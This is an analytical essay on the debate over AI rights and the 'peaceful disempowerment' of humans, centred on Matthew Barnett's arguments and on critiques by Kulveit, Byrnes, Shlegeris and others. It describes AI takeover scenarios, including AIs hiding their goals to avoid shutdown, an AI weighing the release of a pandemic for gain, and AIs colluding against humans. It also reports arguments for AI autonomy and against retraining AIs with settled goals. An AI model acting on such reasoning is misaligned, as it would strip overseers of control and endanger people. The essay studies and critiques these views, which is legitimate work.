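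*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the practical case, largely following Salib and Goldstein. Barnett expected AIs that can plan far ahead to arrive within about a decade. An AI has a reason to hide its goals if its owner may shut it down for having the wrong ones, but if it could own property and sign contracts, it could pursue them openly. Barnett adds that humans would lose little by granting rights if alignment turned out to be easy, because AIs that cared about people could give their income to them. He would keep security measures alongside these rights.

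### What counts as peaceful

Barnett opens *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* by questioning a common assumption in writing on AI risk, that a good future requires humans to stay in charge. He thinks this assumption conflates violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, with peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their relative power but go on living alongside AIs in a cooperative society.

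Barnett's idea of a peaceful transition rules out more than war. The transition would not be peaceful if AIs later turned on humans, stole humanity's wealth and left people destitute, or subverted law and politics until humans had no rights. It would also not be peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive in it, which they could do as a side effect of industry, without attacking anyone.

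Barnett's definition rules out a world in which humans lose all their rights, but under it people might still keep their property and access to the courts while losing any effective vote. He describes humans and AIs as sharing power, yet he also expects human influence to fall "eventually to a very low level". The definition also cannot ensure that a transition stays peaceful, because humans would need some power to enforce its conditions and they would be losing that power.

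### Aristocrats after industrialisation

Barnett takes his first comparison from a writer named Beren. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital in most societies, controlled politics and lived on rents. If AIs did the work and humans owned the capital, humanity would resemble this class. Beren drew a discouraging lesson from this, because the aristocracy became a minor or irrelevant force within a century or two of industrialisation. Barnett accepts the history but denies that it was bad for individual aristocrats. Many invested in industry and grew richer. Those who did not invest could still live well, because most of the new wealth was newly produced rather than taken from their estates.

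Commenting on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett gave a second reason not to regret the change. He argued that aristocrats were never the only people who mattered, and that industrialisation made most other people better off.

The comparison shows that a class can lose its dominance without its members becoming poorer, but this happened only in some countries. Russian nobles lost their land without compensation after the revolution of 1917, and many lost their lives. Barnett acknowledges that violence "occasionally erupted", but his argument works only if there is reason to expect the better outcome for humans.

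Aristocrats could also join the class that displaced them, for example by sitting on the board of a railway or training as lawyers. Barnett suggests that people might do something similar by uploading their minds or upgrading their cognition. Without such technology, humans would be like aristocrats whose grandchildren could not find work. Most people would also have no estate to rely on, since they own little today.

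The new rulers were also human. Manufacturers might pass laws that hurt landowners, but both groups needed food and clean air. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, makes this point about companies in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argues that even the people who run a ruthless company need a planet with breathable air, while AIs might not.

### A child who grows up and gains power

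The second comparison supports what Barnett considers his core moral argument, that we should not discriminate against a sophisticated mind because of what it is made of. We let children grow up, gain the freedoms of adults and use them to become powerful. Barnett asks why we should refuse those freedoms to an AI that has the mental capacities for which we grant them to humans.

An obvious answer is that children usually grow up to want worthwhile things, whereas an AI might want only to calculate digits of pi. Barnett thinks advanced AIs are more likely to have preferences as varied and complex as ours. He offers little evidence for this prediction, but if he is right, people whose only objection is that AIs might have worthless goals would have to drop it.

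A stronger difference is numbers, since a company could release a million copies of one adult AI in a day. Kaspar Brandner, another commenter on the December essay, expects that granting AIs some rights would soon lead to a huge number of AIs with rights, who would press for more and eventually for the vote. Barnett replied by asking about emulated humans (computer copies of human minds), since it would seem unjust to deny them the freedoms of biological people. Brandner answered that his worry about numbers applied to them too, so it does not depend on what a mind is made of.

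Barnett pointed out that human populations would also eventually exhaust their resources. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply a population by more than 10⁴³ in 10,000 years. Society could cap the numbers of both humans and AIs, or rely on rising prices to discourage people from creating more of either. Brandner doubted that prices would be enough, because whoever creates a new agent does not pay for everything the agent will consume over its life.

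Equal treatment also permits limits on power. Many democracies let any citizen grow up to become president but use term limits to prevent presidencies for life, and competition law restrains companies that grow too dominant. Barnett's principle forbids rules that single out AIs for being made of silicon, but it would allow a cap on how much wealth or authority anyone, human or AI, could hold. Such a cap might keep humans from losing control.

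### People engineered to serve their parents

In his third comparison, Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them. The law would protect her from abuse and give her whatever rights a servant needs. If she developed wishes of her own, even one as harmless as collecting paperclips, her parents would call her misaligned and either replace her or rewrite her mind. Barnett expects most readers to find this horrifying. He argues that many researchers think about AI the way these parents think about their child, and that the main difference is what the servant is made of.

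The example combines two possible wrongs: overriding wishes that somebody already has, and creating somebody who wants to serve from the start. A developer who trained an AI to enjoy helping people might do only the second. Barnett judges lives mainly by whether preferences are satisfied, and by that standard a willing servant who gets what she wants is doing well. To condemn her creation, he would need to value autonomy for its own sake. Bales (2024) takes that approach in *Against Willing Servitude*, objecting on grounds of autonomy to designing AI servants that have moral status.

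One reader of Barnett's essay thought the problem was already visible. Developers had trained the AIs of that time to be subservient, the reader argued, so if Claude 3.5 Sonnet received legal rights, its maker, Anthropic, could simply ask it to sign them all away. Legal rights might not give such an AI much independence.

Another reader asked whether companies could train AIs at all if changing their goals resembles brainwashing. Barnett replied that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, is plausibly more like raising a child. But once an AI has a settled identity and long-term goals, he said, overriding them needs a justification. He added that if an AI unexpectedly resisted training in a sophisticated way, its developers would have reason to reconsider what they were doing. Comparing fine-tuning to raising a child is a large concession, because it lets developers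 instil human-friendly values before an AI's own preferences have settled.

Barnett also accepts that someone could consistently support controlling AIs if the AIs would otherwise seize power by force. The comparison therefore counts against keeping AIs as servants for convenience, but it cannot show that freeing them would be safe.

### Preferences and timing

In *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), Barnett says he is close to being a pure preference utilitarian, someone who thinks we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever holds them. He also denies that there is a real boundary between conscious and unconscious beings, though he accepts that beings differ in abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness. An AI's preferences could therefore matter to him even if the AI had no experiences in the ordinary sense, a view many people would reject.

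This ethical view explains why he wants more for AIs than protection from harm. He thinks an adult's well-being depends largely on the freedom to choose a job, earn money and own things, because these freedoms let people pursue their own goals. He compares the present legal status of AIs to slavery. Animals and small children have preferences that matter too, but he would not give them economic rights, since they could not use such rights in the same way.

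A reader asked whether companies must then have moral worth, since they consistently prefer profit. Barnett answered that a company's pursuit of profit mostly reflects what its shareholders want, though he did not rule out group minds. By the same reasoning, if an AI's preferences mostly reflect what its maker trained it to want, satisfying them may amount to satisfying the maker.

Preference utilitarianism also has to count what humans want. Brandner thinks most people want their human descendants to control the future. He argues that this preference needs no further justification, just as death is bad for us because we do not want to die. Barnett could reply that AIs would have preferences too. Suppose 8 billion humans want humans to stay in charge and 80 billion AIs want control themselves. If every preference has equal weight, the AIs' preference outweighs the humans' by ten to one. But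 a company could then decide the question by building more AIs. Before anyone builds them, only the preferences of existing beings count, unless those of merely possible beings count as well.

Alex Mallen, another commenter, objected that some AIs might prefer to stop everyone else from ever pursuing their own goals. Giving such AIs control could frustrate far more preferences than it satisfies, which would be a bad outcome even by Barnett's own standard.

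Barnett is more cautious about timing than about the final outcome. He would extend AIs' freedoms gradually because they are harder to predict than children. He thinks the law could restrict dangerous AIs as it restricts violent people, and that it should aim for the mix of freedoms and limits that is best for humans and AIs together. In December 2024 he thought language models did not yet qualify for these freedoms because they lacked stable preferences and long-term plans, so neither threats nor promises of rights could influence them.

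### Growing richer while losing the world

Gradual reform is a safeguard only while humans can still stop or reverse it, and that ability could fade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human wealth starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while AI wealth starts at 1 and grows by 25 per cent.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
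| 10 | 134 | 9 | 94% |
| 20 | 181 | 87 | 68% |
| 30 | 243 | 808 | 23% |
| 50 | 438 | 70,065 | 0.6% |

Hardly anything seems to change in the first decade. AIs overtake humans in year 24, and after 50 years humans own almost none of the total wealth, though they are more than four times as rich as when they started.

Barnett sees no harm in this if the AIs have earned their wealth lawfully. In June 2025 he compared it to immigration, which can reduce the native population's share of influence while making both natives and immigrants better off. The humans in the table lose only relative to the AIs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales likewise separates AI empowerment from human disempowerment, and asks when the first leads to the second.

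A critic sees the same table as a transfer of control from humans to AIs, because the critic is concerned with how much people can decide, while Barnett measures how much they can buy. Whoever holds the wealth decides which factories get built and which research gets done, and can influence governments. Humans began with 99 per cent of that power and ended with less than 1 per cent. If they cannot win it back, AIs will control the future permanently.

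A relative loss can also become an absolute one. Total wealth in the example grows about 700-fold. If land prices rose at the same rate, human wealth would buy less than 1 per cent of the land it could have bought at the start. Homeowners could stay in their homes, but renters might be unable to afford anywhere to live. Barnett would object to that outcome, but property rights would not prevent it, because nobody would have stolen anything.

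Brandner argues that people want freedom as well as wealth, so even if everyone remained comfortable, they might find themselves in "an artificial paradise inside a golden cage". Today people can join together to change a law, but that would achieve much less if AIs controlled nearly everything the law covered.

A transition can be peaceful without anyone having agreed to it. When another commenter argued that people should consent before running a large risk of violent disempowerment, Barnett replied that society never consented to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. He prefers to weigh harms against benefits, and he thinks faster progress is worth that risk to people alive today. The commenter then imagined 100 randomly chosen people studying the question for several months with expert help. Barnett doubted that they would learn enough or that their verdict would change his mind.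 Barnett is right that nobody voted on farming, but Assadi uses farming as his example of competition leading humanity to an outcome almost no one would have chosen.

Barnett goes further than tolerating a peaceful loss of human power. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he wrote that a flourishing AI civilisation with relatively disempowered humans "could be worth pushing for".

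### How AIs would come to own anything

The table assumes that AIs can build up wealth. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, asked where they would get it. Some people might give AIs money, but he doubted they would give much. A government could pay AIs a basic income, but then anyone could bankrupt the government by making endless copies of AIs, unless it controlled who created them.

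AIs could also work for wages. Finnveden expected most people to prefer AIs that do what their users intend over independent AIs that demand good pay. Even if nobody could build obedient AIs, he expected, as Hanson does, that competition among copies would push pay down to the cost of running them. He added that ordinary people had gained on the aristocracy by earning wages. If AIs could not do the same, Barnett's comparison would not hold.

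Barnett first explained why independent AIs would exist. Developers might try to give an AI certain goals and fail. An AI loyal to a billionaire might keep carrying out his wishes after his death and resist anyone who tried to redirect it. Some people might also create independent AIs deliberately, for the same reasons people have children.

He compared AIs to emancipated slaves, most of whom received little property but gained some autonomy by working for wages. He saw nothing wrong with AIs earning only enough to subsist, but thought they might earn more at first because labour is scarce today compared with capital. He suggested that if GPT-4o could own itself, it might earn $20 a month, cover its hosting costs and have some money left for other goals. Regulations that made new AIs expensive to create could keep AI wages higher for longer.

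Emancipation is a better example of autonomy than of growing wealth, because the descendants of people enslaved in the United States still own far less than a proportionate share of the country's wealth. If all AIs earned only enough to cover their running costs, they would save nothing. Their wealth in the table would stay at 1, and humans would still own 99.8 per cent of the total after 50 years.

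However, a small group of successful AIs could change this. If most AIs saved nothing, but a few that began with 0.01 between them increased their wealth by 25 per cent a year, those few would overtake humans in year 48 instead of year 24. Finnveden's objection therefore holds only if low wages or the law keep almost every AI from accumulating capital.

Access to good investments could matter more than wages in determining humans' share of wealth. Ian Turner, replying to Barnett's comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether AIs would manage capital better than people and so end up owning all of it. Humans might avoid this by hiring AIs to invest for them. If both groups earned 25 per cent a year, but people with a fortune of 100 spent 22 in the first year, their wealth would grow by only 3 per cent. Their share would then shrink because they chose to live well, whereas if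 AIs kept the best investments for themselves, it would shrink without humans having chosen that.

### Whether AIs would combine against humans

Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment has little practical value if AIs would turn to violence. Byrnes raised this problem in December 2024, when he compared the practical case for AI rights to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. Wherever the law sets limits, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for secret ways to get it.

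Barnett replied that people with different values often live together in peace. He cited James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things. Like Assadi, he thinks even an AI that wanted only paperclips would usually do better by earning them lawfully, at least while its abilities were roughly human.

Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that could release a pandemic without falling ill. Suppose it is stuck in a contract with incompetent humans, would double its wealth if they died, and has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if it would lose everything if caught, its expected wealth after releasing the pandemic would be 1.2 times what it has now, because it has a 60 per cent chance of doubling its wealth. Fearon's theory suggests a bargain that both sides prefer, but here that would mean paying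 the AI not to kill people, and it could demand more later.

Byrnes worried even more that AIs would all agree to kill humans and divide their property. As humans grew weaker, they would have less to offer in return for peace, and eventually the AIs might offer them only a painless death. Barnett thought that AIs would create so much wealth that even extortion would leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, and that humans could probably secure a "comfortable retirement". He admitted that he had not fully defended this. A world without AIs is also a low standard, since people could instead compare their position with a world in which they had AI's benefits and kept control.

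Barnett's main reply was that humans would become less worth attacking as they became easier to defeat. Hunter-gatherers rarely interfere with anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to harm them. Byrnes might object that people destroy wild animals' habitats without any ill will. Barnett thinks humans differ from animals because they can negotiate agreements and might upgrade themselves. He also expects AIs to protect less capable agents because better AIs will one day surpass them too. Assadi later developed this argument.

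The history of hunter-gatherers is less reassuring than their present position, because they lost most of their land to farmers and settlers who wanted to use it. The table also suggests that the danger could be greatest partway through the transition. In year 10, taking all human property would make AIs about fifteen times as rich, but humans might still be able to stop them. In year 24, it would nearly double AIs' wealth, and by then they might be strong enough to succeed. In year 50, it would add only 0.6 per cent. Barnett's argument is therefore weaker for the middle of the transition than for the beginning and the end.

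The two also disagreed about why people obey rules. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has an innate desire to look good to people they respect, so most police officers and judges stay honest even when nobody is watching. If AIs lacked this desire, society would also need safeguards against the AIs that enforced its rules. Barnett attributes most social behaviour to cultural evolution, in which norms spread because they work. He gave cheating with ChatGPT as a case where a norm failed because breaking it benefited the cheaters, and expected schools to respond by changing the rules. That response depends on who controls the rules, and once AIs held most of the power, the AIs that broke the rules might also be the ones that made them.

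Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for keeping untrustworthy AIs under control, joined the discussion in June 2025. He sided with Byrnes and thought the main disagreement was about how AI would develop. Barnett expected abilities to grow gradually and to be spread among many AIs, which would make it harder for them to seize power together. Despite siding with Byrnes, Shlegeris guessed that he would prefer making it easier for AIs to have property rights.

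Shlegeris said his concern was almost entirely about AIs taking power through acts such as hacking, bribery and election interference. Barnett objected that an AI without rights breaks the law by seeking any autonomy at all, like a prisoner who escapes to live quietly. Shlegeris clarified that he meant acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. An AI that openly ran a software consultancy and refused to hand over its earnings would not worry him in the same way. If he could be sure that AIs would never lie or break the law in this sense, most of his fears about disempowerment would go away. Brandner's fears would remain, because honest, law-abiding AIs could still end up owning nearly everything.

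## Jan Kulveit's accusation and Matthew Barnett's answer

In a LessWrong post in autumn 2025, Jan Kulveit attacked an essay that Mechanize had published on 6 October and accused at least one of the company's founders of successionism. Matthew Barnett, a Mechanize founder who wrote the essay with two others, replied in the comments.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman discovered the same process for smelting aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years when they met, yet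 both had irrigation, money and tax officials. Barnett and his co-authors infer that people will build AIs able to do every human job whatever anyone decides now, so a company can only hasten this or wait for others to do it. They say we should be glad, because full automation will bring great wealth and medical cures.

Kulveit objected that this leaves out human agency. Humanity coordinates badly now, but it might learn to do better, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. A critic of Kulveit replied that such a civilisation might take centuries to appear, whereas the problem would arrive within decades.

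Other commenters argued about the history. One pointed out that China kept the secret of making silk from the West for centuries, although rivals had strong reasons to want it. Barnett and colleagues could accept this example, because they agree that people can delay a technology and deny only that people can forgo one with overwhelming advantages. Delay may still matter a great deal. Another commenter compared it to stopping a car at 60 miles an hour, where braking gently is much better for the passengers than hitting a wall.

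An inevitable invention can also be governed by different laws. Somebody may have been bound to invent the telephone, but for much of the twentieth century Americans got theirs from a private company and Britons from the Post Office. AIs that do every job might likewise belong to companies, governments or themselves.

### The accusation

Kulveit criticized the authors personally, saying the essay showed how "smart people do evil things" and then find clever reasons to think themselves heroes. As far as he understood, at least one author did not believe in consciousness, yet held that future AIs would matter morally simply because they had goals. He thought this philosophy led that author to welcome arbitrary AIs as humanity's successors. Kulveit did not say whom he meant, but another commenter pointed to Barnett, saying that his published ethical views bore on the question and did not appear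 in the essay.

Barnett's writing gives some support for the word "arbitrary". By April 2024, he had written in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that even if he strongly disagreed with an advanced AI's values, he would see value in satisfying its preferences and would try to respect its legal rights. He takes the same attitude to people whose values he rejects, and he had little faith that humans were kinder by nature than an unaligned AI would be.

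However, respecting someone's rights is different from wanting them in charge. A liberal can defend a fascist's right to own a house and still campaign against him in elections. Barnett goes further than the liberal because he thinks satisfying an AI's preferences adds value to the world. He can still prefer some AIs to others, though, since some would frustrate more preferences than they satisfied.

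Disbelief in consciousness does not explain much here either. A commenter who had once held that view pointed out that the philosopher Daniel Dennett held it too but was not a successionist. The claim that having goals is enough for moral worth matters more, because it means an AI without experiences can have moral worth.

### Barnett's scenario from 2023

Another commenter doubted that the founders were rationalising their work, since they seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit answered by quoting a comment from 2023 in which Barnett described what he then considered the most likely way for AI to go badly:

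1. AIs gradually become better at almost everything.
2. People use them to automate work, and the share of output that AIs and robots produce rises from 10 per cent to nearly all of it within one to ten years.
3. Humans retire and give AIs "all the keys of power", keeping only their titles.
4. AIs control essentially everything, though nearly all of them are content at first to work for humans.
5. The AIs' values drift, and at some point they decide to stop listening to humans and follow different rules.
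6. Humans lose power or die out.

Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad". He was unsure what to do about it, because it could happen without deception and even if developers had aligned their AIs almost perfectly. But if the AIs were not deceiving anyone, people could ask them to predict the outcome and help prevent it. This gave him some hope and was the main reason he put the chance at no more than half.

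Kulveit noticed that Barnett's forecast had hardly changed by 2025, but he now presented the outcome as good and had dropped his earlier reason for thinking people could avoid it. Kulveit took this as further evidence of rationalisation. The evidence is weak because the change of view could have led to the company rather than resulted from it, since a person who comes to think automation is good has an ordinary reason to found a company that speeds it up.

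Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit inferred. He quoted another of his 2023 comments, which called a peaceful AI takeover good. He said his mistake in the scenario was using "disempowerment" without distinguishing the violent kind from the peaceful kind. In the peaceful kind, he said, humans "willingly transfer power to AIs through legal and economic processes", and he thought this would probably be good or at least neutral.

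The second comment from 2023 is good evidence that Barnett did not invent the distinction to defend his company. But it is hard to say which kind of disempowerment his scenario describes. Nobody uses force when humans hand over control. The trouble starts when the AIs stop listening, and by then humans have given away whatever could have made them listen. A transfer could therefore look voluntary for years and then end in violence that would have been impossible without the voluntary handover. The people deciding whether to hand over control would not know which kind of transfer they were starting.

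Barnett could answer that AIs with legal rights would have less need to rebel, so their values could drift without anyone getting hurt. But giving AIs rights would not stop AIs that held all the power from changing the laws humans relied on.

In another exchange about what counts as a takeover, someone offered Barnett a broader definition, under which a takeover would be bad if AIs broke today's cooperative norms, for example by using violence, or if the future turned out to have very little value. The second condition applies even if power changes hands peacefully. Barnett's distinction between violent and voluntary transfers concerns only the method, so he needs a separate argument that the AIs in charge would do something worthwhile.

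### How many lives speed would save

Barnett also argued for developing AI faster because it would produce medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He thought violent disempowerment was possible but unlikely, and doubted that a pause would reduce the risk much. Even if it did, he considered the risk low enough to accept for the sake of those lives.

A rough calculation suggests that this overstates how many lives faster AI development could save. About 60 million people die each year. If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, getting it a year earlier would save about 60 million people, and saving a billion would require getting it nearly 17 years earlier. Billions is closer to the number of lives saved by having AI at all, which Barnett and colleagues think will happen anyway.

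Those 60 million are about 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only present lives, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who also cared about future generations would accept a smaller reduction. Barnett has acknowledged that a strict longtermist, who judges actions mainly by their effects on the very distant future, might scoff at the importance he gives to curing ageing. He could still be right that a pause would achieve almost nothing, but the number of lives at stake is not evidence for that.

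The cures also do not depend on who holds power afterwards. An AI owned by a hospital could discover the same drug as an AI that owned itself. The argument from medicine therefore supports automating research quickly, but Barnett needs his moral argument to show that humans should also transfer power.

### Abundance and bargaining power

When a commenter asked about AIs lawfully buying up farmland, Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad but did not expect it. He thought automation would create so much wealth that providing for every biological human would be easy. People could live on charity, government welfare, help from relatives, interest and dividends, or the sale of their assets. Some might work in jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. He thought these sources together would give most people an adequate standard of living, though perhaps not an incredibly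 high one.

The jobs add less to this list than they seem to. Suppose humans receive 100 in dividends and welfare payments and spend 30 of it on one another's childcare. The carers now have an income, but humans as a group still have only 100 to spend on food, energy and housing from an economy that AIs run. Human jobs can raise that total only if AIs or their owners pay for them. Otherwise, the total depends on what humans own and what others choose to give them.

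Another commenter imagined AIs winning every economic contest "fair and square" until they owned everything, including the rights to all water, partly because nobody cared enough to guarantee people a minimum. More wealth would make that guarantee cheaper, but it would not oblige anyone to provide one. For example, people still go hungry even though the world produces enough food for everyone.

The commenter who had asked about farmland was not satisfied with Barnett's answer either. He argued that society should not aim for a future in which more than 90 per cent of people need welfare or charity while automated agents do the work. He expected jobs reserved for humans to be a "rounding error" compared with the number of people who depend on work. He also thought people would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs, so although Barnett had explained how they might be fed, they would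 have no way to insist on it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues explain why that bargaining power matters. They argue that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with human wishes in two ways. The visible, deliberate way is by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The second is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Institutions depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they cannot function if they neglect people altogether.

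Someone in a rich country can have coffee every morning because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it for money, which she has mainly because she does useful work. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of America's national output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of that output has gone to pay for labour. If AIs did the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to provide what workers want.

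Companies would have little choice about taking part, because a firm that kept humans in charge of investment and purchasing would lose business to faster rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs that AI seems likely to take, which would make AI even more necessary. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

Governments depend on people too. Following the social scientist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states gave ordinary people schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a desperate population can revolt. If AIs generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, a government could survive without its citizens' cooperation. Some governments funded by oil are already partly in this position,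 because they need less from taxpayers and can spend oil revenue on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, because it needed people to spread it. AIs could keep such an ideology going after it had stopped benefiting people.

This account matters for Barnett's hopes for welfare because a government that taxes its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, it no longer needs the people who depend on it. People then protect their economic position by relying on the state just as the state loses one of its reasons to look after them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

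Being needed has never been enough to protect people, though, as the history of serfs and slaves shows. A participant in the LessWrong exchange argued that the powerful had always needed the labour of the masses and had usually treated them badly. He thought ordinary people's position improved when firearms made mass armies worth having, so he feared automated weapons more than automated work. Kulveit replied that one form of power can be used to gain another, since a state with oil money can hire mercenaries. On either account, people whom a government needs neither as workers nor as soldiers would be in a weak position.

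Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with income besides taxes does not have to abandon its citizens. Good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway's ministers, judges and soldiers are still Norwegians, and AIs might replace people in those roles as well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* questions the assumption that technology keeps advancing while people lose influence. If mass unemployment caused an early slump or revolt, investment in AI might stop while the economy still needed people. This obstacle to AI progress would be weaker if AIs and the firms running them also became customers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, because sales would no longer depend only on humans.

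The process could happen without AI rights, but such rights would affect who gained the influence that ordinary people lost. If companies owned the AIs, a government would depend on the companies' shareholders, who might be few but would be human. If AIs owned themselves and paid tax on their earnings, the government would depend on the AIs. It would then have good reason to give them a say, by the same reasoning that links taxation to representation. Private-law rights could therefore lead to political rights even if the original law withheld them.

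### Free sales and a result nobody chose

Barnett calls a peaceful transfer of power voluntary, but a series of voluntary sales may not add up to a voluntary outcome. In an invented example, a hundred families farm a valley and together control its water and its council. AI buyers offer each family 10 more than its farm is worth to it. Each sale also weakens the families' control of the valley, a loss worth 0.2 to every family, whether or not it has sold.

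A family that sells gains 10 and loses 0.2, so it does better by selling whatever the others do. But if all hundred sell, each gains 10 from its own sale and loses 20 from the hundred sales together, which leaves it 10 worse off than if nobody had sold. No one lied to the families or forced them, and each made the best choice it could. They could have protected themselves only by agreeing not to sell and enforcing the agreement, since each would have been tempted to break it.

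The families consented to the sales, but nobody asked them about the result. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this need not matter. If people start with what they are entitled to and every transfer is voluntary, the outcome is just, however unequal. But he also held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, so he could object to AIs that ended up with all the water.

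Barnett judges outcomes by how far they satisfy preferences, so he cannot rely on Nozick anyway. The sales in the valley leave every family worse off by its own standards. A preference utilitarian could approve of them only if the AI buyers gained more than the families lost. The argument would then rest on the AIs' gains, and the families' willingness to sell would matter little.

Many people would never get to decide whether to sell. An employer may lawfully replace its staff, a pension fund may sell its members' shares, and a ministry may let an AI decide who receives benefits, all without asking the people affected. Those who do have a choice may find it worth less over time, because the last family in the valley would gain little by keeping its farm after the other ninety-nine had sold. Countries could face the same pressure, since one that refused to let AIs make decisions might become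 poorer and weaker than its rivals.

The Mechanize essay makes the word "voluntary" even harder to defend. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", but consent usually requires being able to refuse. Barnett could reply that only the technology is inevitable and that people can still decide what legal powers AIs should have. The essay allows that regulation may be possible, but it also claims that certain social structures must emerge at a given stage of development, whatever a culture chooses. If ownership by AIs is one of these structures, humans would be "willing" only in the sense that they did not fight.

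Barnett might answer, as he has before when someone raised consent, that nobody voted for farming or industry either. That is a good reason not to demand a vote on every large change. It is also a reason to call the transfer he has in mind lawful or peaceful, because "voluntary" suggests that humanity made a decision.

People could instead decide on the outcome as a whole. They could debate how much of the economy AIs should own, set a limit, and keep the power to lower it. They might still choose to hand over control, and Kulveit does not rule out that a wiser humanity would. In the valley, the families would have voted on whether to sell all the farms, and they would have rejected the sale.

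### Why successionism spreads

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, also published in October 2025, examines why successionists might believe what they do. Memetics studies how ideas spread from mind to mind and compete for attention. Kulveit argues that an idea can spread because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, whether or not the idea is true.

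Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they work to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also dread catastrophe, feel sad that human skills will stop mattering, and want to be on the winning side. Technology has mostly made life better for centuries, which makes it harder to believe that AI might not. Successionism removes all these tensions, because builders who accept it can see themselves as heroes with history on their side and believe that the future will be good.

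Kulveit thinks the ideology forms on its own from older ideas, including contempt for humanity, the fight against prejudice, the belief that AIs are our children, and an admiration for strength that he traces to Italian fascism. He quotes the Mechanize essay as an example of belief in inevitability. AIs may now spread such ideas too. A chatbot persona that says it is conscious may persuade users to protect it, and so survive when a more modest one would not.

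Successionism could still be true even if all this is correct. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, called it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He thought someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Other readers offered possible explanations for that worry. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that belief in AI catastrophe appeals partly because it feels like knowing a momentous secret. Another wondered whether he found it comforting to expect doom because further bad news would then hurt less.

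Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that succession would be good, and then learn that many AI developers believe it would. If developers were three times as likely to believe this when it was true as when it was false, your estimate should rise to about 43 per cent. If Kulveit is right that the belief would spread among them just as easily either way, your estimate should stay at 20 per cent. His explanation can remove the reason to raise your estimate, but it gives you no reason to lower it.

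Kulveit accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples, but he still thought successionism was a special case because it does not help people predict events or cooperate. He argued that ethics is so difficult that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and said he knew of almost no philosophers who endorsed the forms of successionism he described. Derek Shiller's paper shows that at least one philosopher favours replacement, and perhaps few others have considered the question. The small number of supporters is some evidence against the view, but it does not answer Shiller's premises.

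Kulveit does call successionism "both false and dangerous", and he lists short arguments against it in an appendix. One concerns legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, and he says the main ways to bring about succession against their wishes are force and trickery. This leaves out both the possibility Barnett defends, in which AIs gain power by trading, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people and institutions follow their own incentives until humans no longer matter. To show that such a transfer would be illegitimate, Kulveit needs something like the example of the valley, where people lose what they all wanted to keep even though nobody has forced or tricked them.

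### How far Barnett's answer goes

Barnett does not want humans to die. He calls mass destitution bad and gives saving human lives as his reason for speed, so it is unfair to say that he considers the demise of humans no great matter, if "demise" means people dying. But he also told Kulveit that he hopes he is "working to enable" a peaceful transfer of power. If replacement means that AIs take over as the decision-makers, he accepts the charge that he wants it.

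One possible outcome between these is that humans live well, have few children and slowly dwindle in number, without violence or poverty. In his answer to Kulveit, Barnett does not say whether he would regret this.

Barnett himself forecasts that AIs will end up with most of the power under his proposal. He disputes only that people would suffer as a result. He argues that wealth would be so great that keeping everyone alive would cost almost nothing, while Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that those who controlled the wealth would keep paying. Neither side has settled this, because no society has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people.

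Barnett's answer also leaves open whether losing collective control is already replacement. He argues that a peaceful loss of control would be good or neutral, but a replacement can be good, as when a better government succeeds a worse one. The label is harder to avoid if humans never consented to the loss. A community that hires a manager still governs itself if it can dismiss him, but one that loses its powers through thousands of separate sales may never have decided to stop governing itself. Kulveit can show that humans might lose control in this way, but someone who thinks AIs would use that control better could accept this and still not object.

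## Whether it is defensible to want humans to continue

Kulveit and Barnett could agree on every forecast and still judge a peaceful loss of human control differently. Their disagreement would be about how much it matters that humans, rather than other minds, exist and make the decisions.

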